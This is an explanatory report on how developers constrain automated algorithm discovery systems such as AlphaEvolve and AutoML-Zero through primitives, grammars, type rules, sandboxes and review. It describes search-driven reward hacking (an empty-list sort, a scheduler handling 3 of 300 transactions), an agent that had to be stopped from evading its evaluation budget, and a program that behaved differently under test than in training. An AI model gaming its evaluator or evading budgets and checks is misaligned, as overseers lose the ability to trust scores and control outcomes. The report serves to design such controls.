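# Primitives, search spaces and sandboxes as controls on automated algorithm discovery

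## What is automated algorithm discovery, and where can developers restrict it?

Automated algorithm discovery means using a computer to search for a program that does a given job well, such as training a neural network, scheduling work on a cluster of machines, or constructing a mathematical object with some extreme property. A person specifies how to measure success. The computer then writes and tests programs, perhaps a hundred or perhaps a million, and returns the one with the best score. Engineers have long used computers to tune the numbers inside an algorithm that a person designed, but algorithm discovery lets the computer change the design itself.

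Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoEvo*, state the task as an optimization problem. Slightly simplified, it reads:

Π* = arg min over Π in S of E[F(x | Π)], subject to a budget B

Π is a candidate program, and S is the set of programs the search can choose from. F measures how poorly the candidate performs on a problem instance x (such as one delivery route to plan), E averages F over instances, and B limits the computation used. Developers choose S, F and B, but most of the difficulty in controlling these systems arises because nobody chooses Π*, the final program.

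### One turn of the loop

A puzzle about graphs (dots joined by lines) shows how the search runs. Take 50 dots and draw as many lines as possible without ever making a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. One could search over drawings, adding and deleting lines. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, use this puzzle to explain why it can pay to search over programs that produce a drawing. The best answer has a short description in code, while the countless messy near-misses may have none, so a search over programs tends to steer away from them. One turn goes like this:

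1. Propose. The system writes a candidate program, usually by altering an earlier one.
2. Run. A machine executes the candidate, which outputs a graph.
3. Score. Another piece of code, the evaluator, looks for forbidden triangles and four-line loops and counts the lines. A valid graph with 150 lines beats one with 140.
4. Keep or discard. A good candidate goes into a store from which later proposals start. A bad or broken one drops out.
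5. Repeat, until the budget runs out or somebody stops the search.

The terms for the parts of this loop come from an older field, the automated design of neural networks. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divided that field into search space, search strategy and performance estimation. For programs in general, the search space is the set of all programs the search can propose, and the search strategy is the rule for choosing what to try next. The evaluator estimates performance by running a candidate program and scoring it.

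The difference between the search space and the search strategy matters for control. The strategy can make a program unlikely to appear, but the program remains possible as long as it is in the space. For example, a prompt asking a language model to avoid network calls changes the strategy but not the space, so the search can still produce programs that make them.

### From random search to code evolution

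The simplest strategy is random search, which draws each candidate independently of earlier candidates and their scores. It works when good programs are common, but mostly produces poor ones when they are rare.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs. At each turn it selects one or more parents, favouring programs with better scores. It then makes a changed copy of a parent (the change is called a mutation), scores the copy, and lets it compete for a place in the population. Early systems mutated programs at random. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), for instance, evolved machine-learning algorithms this way.

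In code evolution, a large language model performs the mutation step. The model takes a parent program, often with its score and a few other good programs, and writes a revised version. Its changes are far more likely to run than random ones, and they can draw on what the model learned about algorithms in training.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested how much evolution adds by comparing three code-evolution methods on five tasks with independent sampling, in which the model saw only the task description each time. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. An evolved proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because its prompt included earlier programs. Given equal tokens, evolution did better by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three it did better by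 23 to 28%, all on one geometry problem where improving a good program kept producing gains. These margins are lower bounds, since sampling had levelled off by the end of the comparison and evolution was still improving. Still, on many tasks the model's first drafts already achieve most of the gains, and restricting only the selection of parent programs would not affect those drafts.

The best program is also often only a few generations removed from the starting code. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs and traced each best program back to its starting code. There were typically six generations on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming. The most common kind of edit was adjusting numerical settings. About 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same search.

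### AlphaEvolve

The best-known code-evolution system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Users give it a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*).

The initial program has to run, but it can be as simple as a one-line function that returns a constant (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Special comment lines mark the start and end of each editable region, the part of the file that the search may change. Everything outside these regions is a fixed skeleton that connects the evolving code to the evaluator.

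From there the system runs on its own. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from their code and scores. A language model returns a list of edits, each specifying a passage of code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, sends the new program to the evaluator, and stores the result. Users can arrange the tests in a cascade, so that a candidate reaches the tests that need more compute only after passing those that need less. The database also keeps the programs varied, partly by maintaining separate populations that evolve in parallel, because a search that always builds on the best program so far tends to stop improving.

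In much of the mathematical work, each evolved program is a search procedure rather than the answer itself. It has a fixed time (1,000 seconds in one example that Novikov and colleagues give) to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to a language model can then start a fast search through millions of constructions. The evaluator is therefore running a second search, inside the first, that no developer wrote. AlphaEvolve used such methods to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

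*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and used about a million samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. FunSearch still made discoveries within its tighter format. On the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points with no three in a line, developers fixed a skeleton, a simple procedure that adds points one by one, and the search evolved only the rule for choosing the next point. It found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues grant that a fixed skeleton may shut out some programs, but they found that it improved results overall because the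 model no longer had to rewrite the familiar parts and risk breaking them.

AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, announced its general release on July 9, 2026. Google's service provides the language models, the program database and the component that writes prompts. Customers write the evaluator and run it on machines of their choice. They are also responsible for its networking, security and access controls, according to Google Cloud's documentation page *Quantify the optimization target*. Much of the job of restricting the search has therefore passed from the laboratory that built AlphaEvolve to its customers.

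In newer designs such as AlgoEvo, a language-model agent decides when to read code, edit it, run a diagnosis or ask for a score, instead of following a fixed loop. Because the agent writes and runs its own code, Qiu and colleagues added cross-checked counters to stop it from evading its evaluation budget. They also discarded any run that scored a candidate outside the official evaluator.

### Why the results are hard to bound

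Suppose a developer wants a faster sorting routine, and the evaluator checks only that the output list is in increasing order and measures the time. A program that returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is never out of order, and it takes almost no time to run. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a gap in the evaluator instead of solving the intended problem. It can happen without anyone intending it if the evaluator has a gap and the search favors any program that scores well.

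Real cases are similar. In one task studied by Oved and colleagues, programs had to arrange 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The top program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. The search then bred new programs from it, as it does from any high scorer, and in the worst run the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit. After the researchers credited only programs that scheduled every transaction, the fivefold advantage over independent sampling shrank to 2%.

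Open-endedness is the capacity of a search to keep producing new and useful things that its designers did not foresee. For example, a building manager might use a search to make the lifts run better. A search over one number, the seconds an idle lift waits before returning to the ground floor, will find the best number and stop. A search over whole programs might find that the lifts can divide the floors among themselves, and later that the canteen's opening hours predict the lunchtime crowd. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the property by novelty and learnability with respect to an observer. Roughly, the output has to keep surprising people while still making sense to someone who has followed it so far, which rules out random noise.

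Developers want the canteen discovery and not the empty list. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that the same process produces both, drawing on 26 cases of machine-learning systems that surprised the researchers building them. A search is useful because it finds what nobody specified, so nobody can list beforehand everything it might return. Reading every candidate is also impractical. AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs over several days, many of them thousands of lines long, according to Bäuerle and colleagues.

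### Where the controls act

Developers can restrict a search without knowing the answer in advance. They can exclude some algorithms from what it can produce, confine what it can do while running, and filter what people put into use. For example, there are four different ways to deal with the risk that a candidate might open a network connection.

The developer can make a network connection impossible to express by building candidates from primitives (basic operations such as "multiply") that include no networking operations. If candidates can contain a network call, the developer can run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network, where the call fails. A checker can also detect the call and reject the candidate, or a reviewer can decline to deploy the program after it has run and scored well.

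These controls fail in different ways. Harmless-looking primitives may combine into something harmful, a sandbox may have a hole, a checker may miss a forbidden call written in an unusual way, and a reviewer may not understand the code. The controls also act at different times, and a reviewer sees a program only after it has run in the evaluator, perhaps many times.

| Control | Where it acts on the loop | Main effect |
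|---|---|---|
| Primitive operations | Before any proposal | Makes some programs impossible to express |
| Language or editable region | At the proposal | Makes some programs impossible to express, or rejects edits outside the boundary |
| Sandbox | While a candidate runs | Limits what it can reach |
| Compute budget | While a candidate runs, and over the whole search | Limits time and memory, and the number of candidates |
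| Simplification | After scoring, mostly on the winners | Excludes little by itself, but helps reviewers judge |
| Review | Between the search and its use | Withholds programs |

A control's name can be misleading about its effect. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises customers to scan each candidate for "forbidden primitives", such as Python's commands for reaching the operating system, and to give it no score if any appear. These primitives remain in the search space because the model can still write them, so the protection depends on the scan catching them. The same page recommends verifying that the code outside the editable region has not changed, which is also a check made after the model has written the candidate.

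Rejecting a program outright gives the search no information about how close it came to passing. Google's *Quantify the optimization target* nonetheless treats correctness as a hard gate, so that a wrong program fails however fast it is, and calls this the main defence against gaming the metric. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* instead recommends turning even hard constraints into graded penalties, since a program that passes four tests out of five is a better starting point than one that passes none. But Google's page on reward hacking warns that the search may favour a program that violates a constraint if its gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty. For a constraint that must hold in the final program, it is safer to use graded scores during the search and a hard gate at the end.

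The compute budget can limit both each candidate program and the search as a whole. FunSearch discarded any program that exceeded its time or memory limit. A cap on the number of candidates limits the whole search, and these caps vary widely. *RecRSI* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for discovering recommendation algorithms and allowed each system only 12 full training-and-evaluation runs.

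Simplification and review come last, when the high-scoring programs that remain are few enough for a person to examine. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its software. Its director of engineering, quoted by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, says that engineers there "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision," so they decide what counts as success and what ships. Earlier controls determine what the candidates can contain and what they can do while they run.

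## What does the choice of primitive operations decide?

Leaving an operation off the list of primitives excludes a program from the search space only if the program needs that operation and the remaining primitives cannot be combined to imitate it. This condition is hard to meet because combinations of primitives can imitate many other operations.

### Closure and sufficiency

Genetic programming is an older field that evolves programs by random mutation and recombination. In 1992, John Koza set out two requirements for its primitive sets, which he called closure and sufficiency.

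Closure means every operation accepts every value it might receive. Random edits plug the output of any operation into any other, so without closure many candidates crash. Ordinary division lacks closure because it fails when the divisor is zero. The usual fix is "protected" division, which returns a fixed value, typically 1, when the divisor is zero. Similarly, a robot's "move ahead" operation can do nothing when a wall is in front of it.

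Developers can also let bad programs fail and give them a very low score, but if most programs fail, selection has few differences in score to act on. *AutoML-Zero*, which evolved machine-learning algorithms, stopped any program whose calculations produced an infinite or undefined value and gave it an accuracy of zero.

A set of primitives is sufficient if it can express a solution to the problem. AND, OR and NOT can express every function of true-or-false inputs. The four arithmetic operations can only approximate the exponential function. Outside such well-understood cases, developers usually cannot tell beforehand whether a set is sufficient.

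Koza wanted a sufficient set of primitives so that searches would succeed. A developer who wants to exclude some behaviour needs a set that is insufficient for it. Insufficiency, like sufficiency, is hard to establish because it depends on every possible combination of the primitives.

### Machine learning from high-school mathematics

When Google researchers built AutoML-Zero, most automated machine learning assembled neural networks from layers that experts had designed. The researchers wanted much less human influence on the result. They chose 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school: arithmetic, trigonometry, exponentials and logarithms, vectors and matrices, averages, and random numbers. They deliberately left out derivatives, matrix decompositions and all machine-learning concepts.

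Each candidate program has three functions. Setup runs once and fills in starting values. Predict takes the features of one example and computes an answer. Learn then receives the correct answer and adjusts the program's memory. All three share that memory, which in the main experiments had 8 slots for single numbers, 14 for vectors and 3 for matrices. An instruction reads from some slots, applies one operation and writes the result to another slot.

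The evaluator trains a candidate one example at a time. It copies the features into a vector slot, runs Predict, reads the prediction from a fixed number slot, writes the correct answer into another slot, and runs Learn. After training, it runs only Predict on a fresh set of validation examples and computes the score from those predictions.

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. For linear regression, one of the simplest learning tasks, the team drew programs at random and found that about one in 10^7 beat a hand-designed regressor. For some tasks, it was one in 10^12. These figures overstate how common good programs are in the full space, because the team fixed the programs' length and allowed only the operations that a known solution needs. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and random search found no good programs on nonlinear data.

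To check that evolution could handle nonlinear data, the team generated examples from small "teacher" neural networks with random weights. With one teacher to match, the search copied its weights into the program as constants. With 100 teachers, constants no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Backpropagation calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The primitives were a strong hint, since the set held only the 14 operations found in a two-layer network trained this way, although it did not include a derivative.

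The main experiment removed the hint and started the search from empty programs, with 58 operations available to Predict and to Learn. It ran on 10,000 processor cores. Its tasks were small two-class problems made from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on the full-sized images, against 82.22% for a two-layer neural network and 77.65% for a linear model. The team tuned both baselines with as much computation as the search used. The evolved program also beat them on three other image collections. It computed gradients correctly and rescaled them to a standard length, a technique that human researchers also use.

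When they announced *AutoML-Zero*, its developers conceded that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". A two-layer network was also a weak baseline by the standards of 2020. The result is better evidence about the effect of restricting primitives, because the search found gradient descent even though the developers had deliberately left derivatives out of the available operations.

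### Why a removed operation can come back

The simplest case shows how this is possible. Suppose a model predicts p = w·x, where x is the input and w the weights, and the correct answer is y. Calculus gives the slope of the error ½(y − p)² with respect to w, which is −(y − p)x. To reduce the error, move w a small step η in the opposite direction:

w ← w + η(y − p)x

The right-hand side contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication. In the notation of AutoML-Zero, where s marks a single number and v a vector, it takes four instructions:

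```
s2 = s0 - s1    # correct answer minus prediction
s2 = s2 * s3    # times the step size
v2 = s2 * v0    # times the input
v1 = v1 + v2    # change the weights
```

The developers had left out the operation that turns any formula into its derivative. But a learning algorithm needs the derivative of only one formula, and if that formula uses only arithmetic, so does its derivative. Evolution can find that derivative by trial and error. The hidden units of the two-layer network compute max(0, x), so the network also needs the slope of that function. The slope is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, which is what the step function on the high-school list returns.

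Removing a primitive therefore removes a behaviour only if the remaining primitives cannot rebuild it. Suppose a developer deletes "max", which returns the larger of two numbers, but keeps "abs", which drops a minus sign. Then:

max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|) / 2

A developer who wants to exclude "max" by deleting primitives must also delete "abs", because the larger of two numbers is half the total of their sum and their gap. For 3 and 7, that is (10 + 4)/2 = 7. Even without "abs", a program can use multiplication, logarithms and exponentials to compute |x| as exp(½ log x²) for every x except zero, and so can still compute "max". The developer would therefore have to delete much of the list of primitives to exclude "max".

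Programs can also rebuild constants from other operations. Instead of a fixed learning rate (the step size η above), some programs in AutoML-Zero used the length of a vector, which happened to be a good value on the search tasks. A developer who tried to control the learning rate by checking the program's constants would have missed it. On larger inputs the length could stop being a good value and accuracy could drop dramatically, until the team found the line by hand and put in a constant.

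Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, pursued this kind of rebuilding as far as possible. His warm-up is a classic exercise, turning x into −x using only "add 1", "subtract 1" and "take the reciprocal". It takes six steps. Starting from 2, they give 1/2, 3/2, 2/3, −1/3, −3 and −2.

He then took the 36 constants, variables, functions and operations of a scientific calculator, removed them one at a time, and had a computer search for formulas that rebuilt what was missing. He ended with the constant 1 and a single operation:

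eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y)

The exponential function is eml(x, 1), because ln(1) is zero. The logarithm is eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)). Addition, multiplication, π and the trigonometric functions can be written as longer expressions, with complex numbers in the intermediate steps.

According to *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026), most people before April 2026 would have called such an operator impossible, although abstract algebra already had a construction for merging several two-input operations into one. Expert intuition about what a small set of operations cannot do is therefore weak evidence. Before relying on the absence of an operation, a developer can at least use Odrzywołek's procedure to search for it among combinations of the others. Finding a formula shows that the operation can be built from them, but a search that finds nothing may have stopped too early.

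Removing a primitive operation still has an effect, because the rebuilt version is longer and harder to find. The shortest eml formulas that Odrzywołek found take 17 symbols for multiplication, 19 for addition and 29 for the number one half. He also trained networks of eml units to recover known formulas from data. From random starting points, every run succeeded when the formula was two levels deep, about a quarter did at three or four levels, fewer than 1% did at five, and none of 448 did at six. When he started from a slightly altered copy of the right answer, every run returned to it, even at six levels, so the random starts had failed to find a formula that was in the search space.

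Deleting a primitive can therefore hinder a search by random mutation even when it doesn't make the algorithm impossible to find. It probably hinders a language model much less, because the model may have learned the formula for "max" in training and can write it in one edit.

The choice of primitives can guarantee that a search never produces an unwanted behaviour only if every combination of the primitives shares a property that the behaviour lacks. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (Real, Rossini and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for the four arithmetic operations. Any finite combination of them is a ratio of polynomials, which grows roughly like some power of x. The function 2^x eventually outgrows every power, so no such combination can match it along the whole number line.

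Even this proof does not rule out close approximations. The same researchers' search found a program of ten arithmetic operations that computes 2^x to 14 significant figures for x between 0 and 1. It is more than a million times more accurate than earlier approximations of that size. A standard technique extends the result to all inputs by splitting x into a whole number and a fraction and handling the whole-number part separately. If a developer had left out exponentials to keep them out of the results, the restriction would have achieved almost nothing for inputs between 0 and 1.

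### What arithmetic cannot supply

AutoML-Zero names batch normalisation and convolution as techniques outside its search space. Batch normalisation rescales values using statistics from a batch of examples, but the evaluator supplied only one example at a time. A program could in principle keep a running average in memory, which is similar but not the same. Convolution applies one small filter at every position in an image.

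The space also had no loops. A program can imitate a short loop by repeating its instructions, but Predict could hold at most 21 instructions and Learn 45. The lack of loops limited the programs partly because they were too short to write the repetitions out. The search would also have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately.

A program cannot open a file or contact a server by calculation alone. A chain of a thousand multiplications still leaves only a number in memory. To open a file, a program has to make a request to the operating system, and an interpreter that implements only arithmetic has no instruction for making one. A candidate might compute the text of a harmful command, but the text would stay in memory unless something outside the program acted on it. Leaving out file and network operations is therefore a much stronger restriction than leaving out "max", provided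 that the interpreter has no bugs that let a program escape it.

The restriction also depends on what the evaluator does with the program's output. *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023) ext ends AutoML-Zero to control a simulated four-legged robot. The program has no "move" operation. At each step, the evaluator copies 37 measurements of the robot's body into memory, runs the program, reads 12 numbers and sends them to the simulator as target angles for the joints. Using only these numbers, an evolved program kept the robot walking after one leg suddenly lost all power, which two kinds of neural network failed to do. On a real robot, the same numbers could also break something. A developer who relies on harmless primitives still has to limit what the output can do, for example by capping the angles before they reach the motors.

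The sequence of arithmetic operations in a program can also affect how fast it runs. In a separate experiment, Real and colleagues scored their programs by speed on Intel processors. The best evolved programs ran more than three times as fast as the best conventional ones. Their sequences of arithmetic led the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, to make an unusual choice that sped them up. The search had no information about compilers, but it found these sequences because it timed each program.

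The best program in AutoML-Zero also used the order in which the evaluator calls the functions, which was not on the list of primitives. The program keeps two sets of weights, the current ones and a running sum of all the weights so far. Predict ends by copying the sum into the slot from which it reads its weights, and Learn puts the current weights back. During training, Learn follows every Predict, so the sum never influences a prediction. Learn never runs during validation, so every prediction from the second example onwards uses the sum.

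This technique is sound because summed weights classify examples just as averaged weights would, and averaging weights over training is a known way to improve a model. When the team removed this feature, accuracy fell by 4.11 percentage points, more than the program's lead over the neural network. But the program behaved differently in training and validation even though no primitive indicated which phase it was in. A less benign program could use the same mechanism to behave differently during the test than elsewhere. If the evaluator had restored the memory after each validation example, the swap would have had no effect, but the search would also have lost its most valuable discovery.

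### Larger building blocks

The AutoML-Zero paper compares simple operations to bricks, and expert-designed layers to prefabricated rooms. Bricks allow many more kinds of house, but it takes longer to find a good one. *Automated Design of Metaheuristic Algorithms* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the same choice for general-purpose search methods. It finds that basic operations carry little human bias, transfer to different problems and may lead to algorithms beyond human experience, but make the search harder. Most researchers who used them evolved only a single step of an algorithm and inserted it into a fixed template, because the space of whole algorithms would have been too large to search.

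Some later searches kept the basic operations and added a few carefully chosen ones. For the robot, Kelly and colleagues added conditional instructions, memory for whole numbers, and up to six extra functions that the search could write. These functions could not call one another, because such calls might never have ended. Real and colleagues added the square root to approximate a Bessel function (a standard function in physics) that behaves like a square root near zero. Their search found a program that used one fewer operation than an approximation designed by hand for that function and was slightly more accurate.

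Searches for optimizers, the rules that adjust a neural network's weights during training, have mostly moved towards using ready-made components. Lion, a well-known optimizer from 2023, came from a search with 45 available functions. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025) limited its search to seven terms taken from existing optimizers. Each candidate was a weighted sum of one to four of these terms, together with settings such as the learning rate. The winner combined the sign of the gradient with the main term of Adam, a standard optimizer. It scored 0.895 on a combined measure, against 0.872 for Adam, though in a single run on small image networks.

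A space like this cannot produce anything very strange, and its winner fits on one line. But even with only seven terms, another term may be able to do the same thing as a deleted one. For example, one term divides the gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the average covers only the latest step, the gradient is divided by its own size, which leaves only its sign. A developer who deleted the sign term would therefore also have to limit the settings of that average.

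Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that unrestricted code yields many invalid or unreadable optimizers, while narrow families yield only local variants of known ones. In *OPTScientist*, they therefore build optimizers from expert-made modules for parts of an update rule, such as its direction, its scale and the information it keeps from earlier steps. These modules can express Adam-style optimizers, Lion and the newer Muon, as well as mixtures that nobody had tried. One such mixture trained language models better than Muon in their tests while using about as much memory. The researchers applied it only to the network's weight matrices and used a standard optimizer for the other parameters, so they restricted where the discovered optimizer was used as well as what it could contain. When the search keeps failing, the system can also add small new operations to the set.

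In code-evolution systems such as AlphaEvolve, by contrast, the language model usually writes in an ordinary programming language such as Python, so the primitives are whatever that language and its libraries offer, including files and network connections. Banning one operation has little effect because the language provides so many other ways to do the same thing. A developer who wants the guarantees of a short list of primitives has to replace Python with a smaller language.

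## How do grammars and type rules exclude programs?

A smaller language needs an exact definition of which programs belong to it. A grammar provides one as a list of replacement rules. Here is a grammar for formulas with two inputs, x and g:

E → x | g | E+E | E×E | sign(E)

E stands for an unfinished expression, and the bars separate the ways to replace it. The function sign returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. To generate a program, a computer starts with E and keeps replacing until no E is left:

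E → E+E → sign(E)+E → sign(g)+E → sign(g)+x

The language is the set of formulas that this process can produce. It excludes x/g because no rule has a division sign, and the fragment "x+" because the addition rule always supplies two expressions. A search that builds programs only with these rules never has to reject either one.

### What one missing rule removes

The depth of an expression is the number of operations nested inside one another, so x has depth 0 and sign(g)+x has depth 2. Let N(d) be the number of expressions of depth at most d. Each is either x or g, a sum or product of two shallower expressions, or the sign of one, which gives:

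N(d) = 2 + 2N(d−1)² + N(d−1), with N(0) = 2

Without the product rule, the squared term appears only once.

| Depth at most | All five rules | Without E×E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 302 | 74 |
| 3 | 182,712 | 5,552 |

Deleting one rule removes 97% of the expressions up to depth 3. Some of them are duplicates, such as x×g and g×x, so a developer can't tell from the count alone which behaviours are gone.

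Without the product rule, the grammar can combine x and g only through addition and the sign function, and no such formula can compute x×g. If every input to either operation changes sign, so does the output. Reversing the signs of x and g therefore reverses the sign of every formula in this smaller language, however deep. But 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3) are both 6. A formula that gives 6 for the first pair must give −6 for the second, so it can't come close to the product either.

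The loss could matter in practice because the smaller language cannot express sign(x×g). If g is the current gradient and x is an average of earlier ones, this expression shows whether they have the same sign, which an optimizer could use to decide how large a step to take.

Even the full grammar cannot express x − g, because every formula in it gives a positive result when x and g are both positive, while x − g can be negative. A developer who forgot to include subtraction might notice only when the search kept failing.

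### Searching inside the rules

*Grammatical Evolution* (Ryan, Collins and O'Neill, 1998) separated the search from the grammar. Evolution changes a string of numbers, and the grammar turns the string into a program. With the five rules above numbered 0 to 4, the remainder after dividing each number by five picks the rule for the leftmost E. The string 12, 9, 21, 40 leaves remainders 2, 4, 1 and 0, which produce sign(g)+x by the same steps as before. A mutation can put any number anywhere in the string, and the finished program still obeys the grammar.

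Some strings never produce a finished program. If every number in the string is 12, each one selects the rule E+E, and the formula would grow forever. When the numbers run out, grammatical evolution rereads the string from the start, and it stops if the program is still unfinished after a fixed number of passes.

O'Neill and Ryan explain in *Under the Hood of Grammatical Evolution* that the system takes its grammar as an input, so it can generate programs in any language, including programs with loops. Developers can exclude more programs by editing one file. They can also make the grammar nearly useless as a control, since a grammar for all of C excludes little except syntax errors.

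A single symbol E works when every value is a number, but it is not enough for programs that also handle matrices and lists, because adding a list to a matrix may make no sense. Koza's closure requirement dealt with this by making every operation accept every value. *Strongly Typed Genetic Programming* (Montana, 1994) instead assigns types to each operation's inputs and output, and the search builds only programs in which these types match. When evolution swaps parts between two programs, it swaps only parts that return the same type. This is like having a separate grammar symbol for each type, and the check needs only the program's text.

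Type rules catch only the errors that the types describe. Matrix inversion takes a matrix and returns a matrix, but some matrices have no inverse, and the type "matrix" doesn't record which. Montana left inversion unprotected and had the system trap such errors at run time.

### A typed language for learning rules

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small language made for one kind of task. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, designed one for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A standard method called DQN trains a network Q to predict the total future reward of taking action a in state s. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is δ², where:

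δ = Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q′(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Q′ is an older copy of the network, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

The search for better loss functions represented each candidate as a graph of at most 20 operations, whose inputs and outputs had types such as state, action, number, list and probability. A network turns a state into a list of numbers, one per action. "MaxList" turns that list into a number and "ArgMaxList" turns it into an action, but neither accepts a state. Before training an agent, the system also checked that the final output was a single number that depended on the network's weights, since otherwise training would change nothing.

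The search evaluated about 20,000 programs in 72 hours on 300 processors. The type rules did little to prevent repetition. Roughly 70% of the proposals behaved the same as an earlier program. The system detected these repeats by comparing outputs on ten random inputs.

One of the best results, DQNReg, was δ² + 0.1 × Q(s, a). The extra term discourages the network from predicting rewards that are too high. A loss found on small grid puzzles could also train agents on Atari games, because the language refers to "a state" and not to the position of a particular object. DQNReg scored 65,516 on Road Runner, against 39,544 for DQN. The factor of 0.1 may partly reflect the language, which has an operation for multiplying by a tenth and only five constants. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest tuning the factor for each environment.

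The language covers only methods close to DQN. *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020) added new inputs, operations and constants to represent policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's action probabilities directly.

### Grammars for neural networks

Neural networks are harder to handle with a grammar because their parts have to fit together. Suppose a network processes an image in two branches and adds the results. If one branch shrinks the image from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 and the other shrinks it to 16 × 16, the addition fails.

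*Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (Schrodi, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) keeps the resolutions of parallel branches equal by including the number of halvings in the grammar's symbols. D1 stands for a part that must halve the resolution once, and D2 for a part that must halve it twice. One rule replaces D2 with a block that has two D1s in sequence on one branch and a D2 on the other. Both branches halve the resolution twice, so their outputs always match in resolution.

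The main grammar generates about 10^446 networks, including the roughly 15,000 in a popular older space. Although each search run trained only 100 networks, the best network from this grammar and its variants had an error of 48.2% on a set of tiny photographs in 120 classes, against 53.2% for the best earlier result. That network also beat the best one in the older space, so the older space had excluded at least one better network.

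These grammars are context-free, meaning the rules for replacing a symbol don't depend on what surrounds it. Some restrictions can't be written as rules of this kind. For example, a context-free grammar can require two stages of a network to have the same number of layers, whatever that number is, but it can't require this of three stages. Schrodi and colleagues also had to add a separate check that the input stays connected to the output, because one available operation replaces its input with zeros.

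*einspace* (Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) defines a broader grammar that can express convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of them. Its central rule replaces a module with one of four things: two modules in sequence, branches that later merge, a module between two reshaping steps, or a single basic operation. The generator tracks the shape of the data and the number of branches, allows only rules that fit, and backtracks if none do.

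Three of the four replacements create more modules, so a network could grow forever. Growth eventually stops if each module produces fewer than one new module on average, which requires choosing the basic operation more than 31% of the time. The researchers set this probability at 32%. There is still no fixed maximum size, so the search also has to check that each new network fits in memory.

A network whose parts fit together can still perform poorly. Across eight datasets, randomly generated networks from einspace averaged 26% accuracy after training. Evolution from random starting networks reached 75%, compared with 73% for a standard hand-designed network and 80% for the best earlier search methods. The grammar has no rule for recurrence, in which a network applies the same step repeatedly along a sequence, so it can't express recurrent networks or newer designs such as Mamba.

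### Why general languages are hard to check

If a developer keeps a general language such as Python, no checker can perfectly pick out the dangerous programs to reject. Alan Turing found the reason in 1936. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a program will stop. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "never stops". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

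Questions about other behaviour have the same problem. If a program makes no network calls and we add a final line that opens a connection, the new program will open it only if the original finishes. A perfect detector of network use could therefore tell whether any such original program finishes, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends this to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs.

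Checkers for general languages can still be useful, but they must sometimes reject a harmless program, miss a harmful one or give no result. Types alone don't remove this limit. The Push language, which Zhao and colleagues describe in their survey, is typed but can express any computation, so its programs can run forever.

A restricted language avoids the problem by allowing only programs that stop, for example by banning recursion and fixing a limit on every loop before it starts. *BeePL* (2025), a language for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, guarantees that programs stop by using restricted loops and types that track what each piece of code may do. An argument like Turing's shows that no language can contain exactly the programs that stop, so such a language always excludes some harmless ones.

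| Guarantee | How a language provides it | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Every program stops | No recursion, and a limit on every loop | Three nested loops of a million steps each, which take about 30 years at a billion steps a second |
| Memory use is bounded | No way to request more memory while running | A bound too large for the machine |
| No input or output | No operations for files or networks | A harmful result that other software acts on |
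| Shapes match | Types or grammar symbols that record shapes | A network that learns nothing useful |

### Making a language model use a small language

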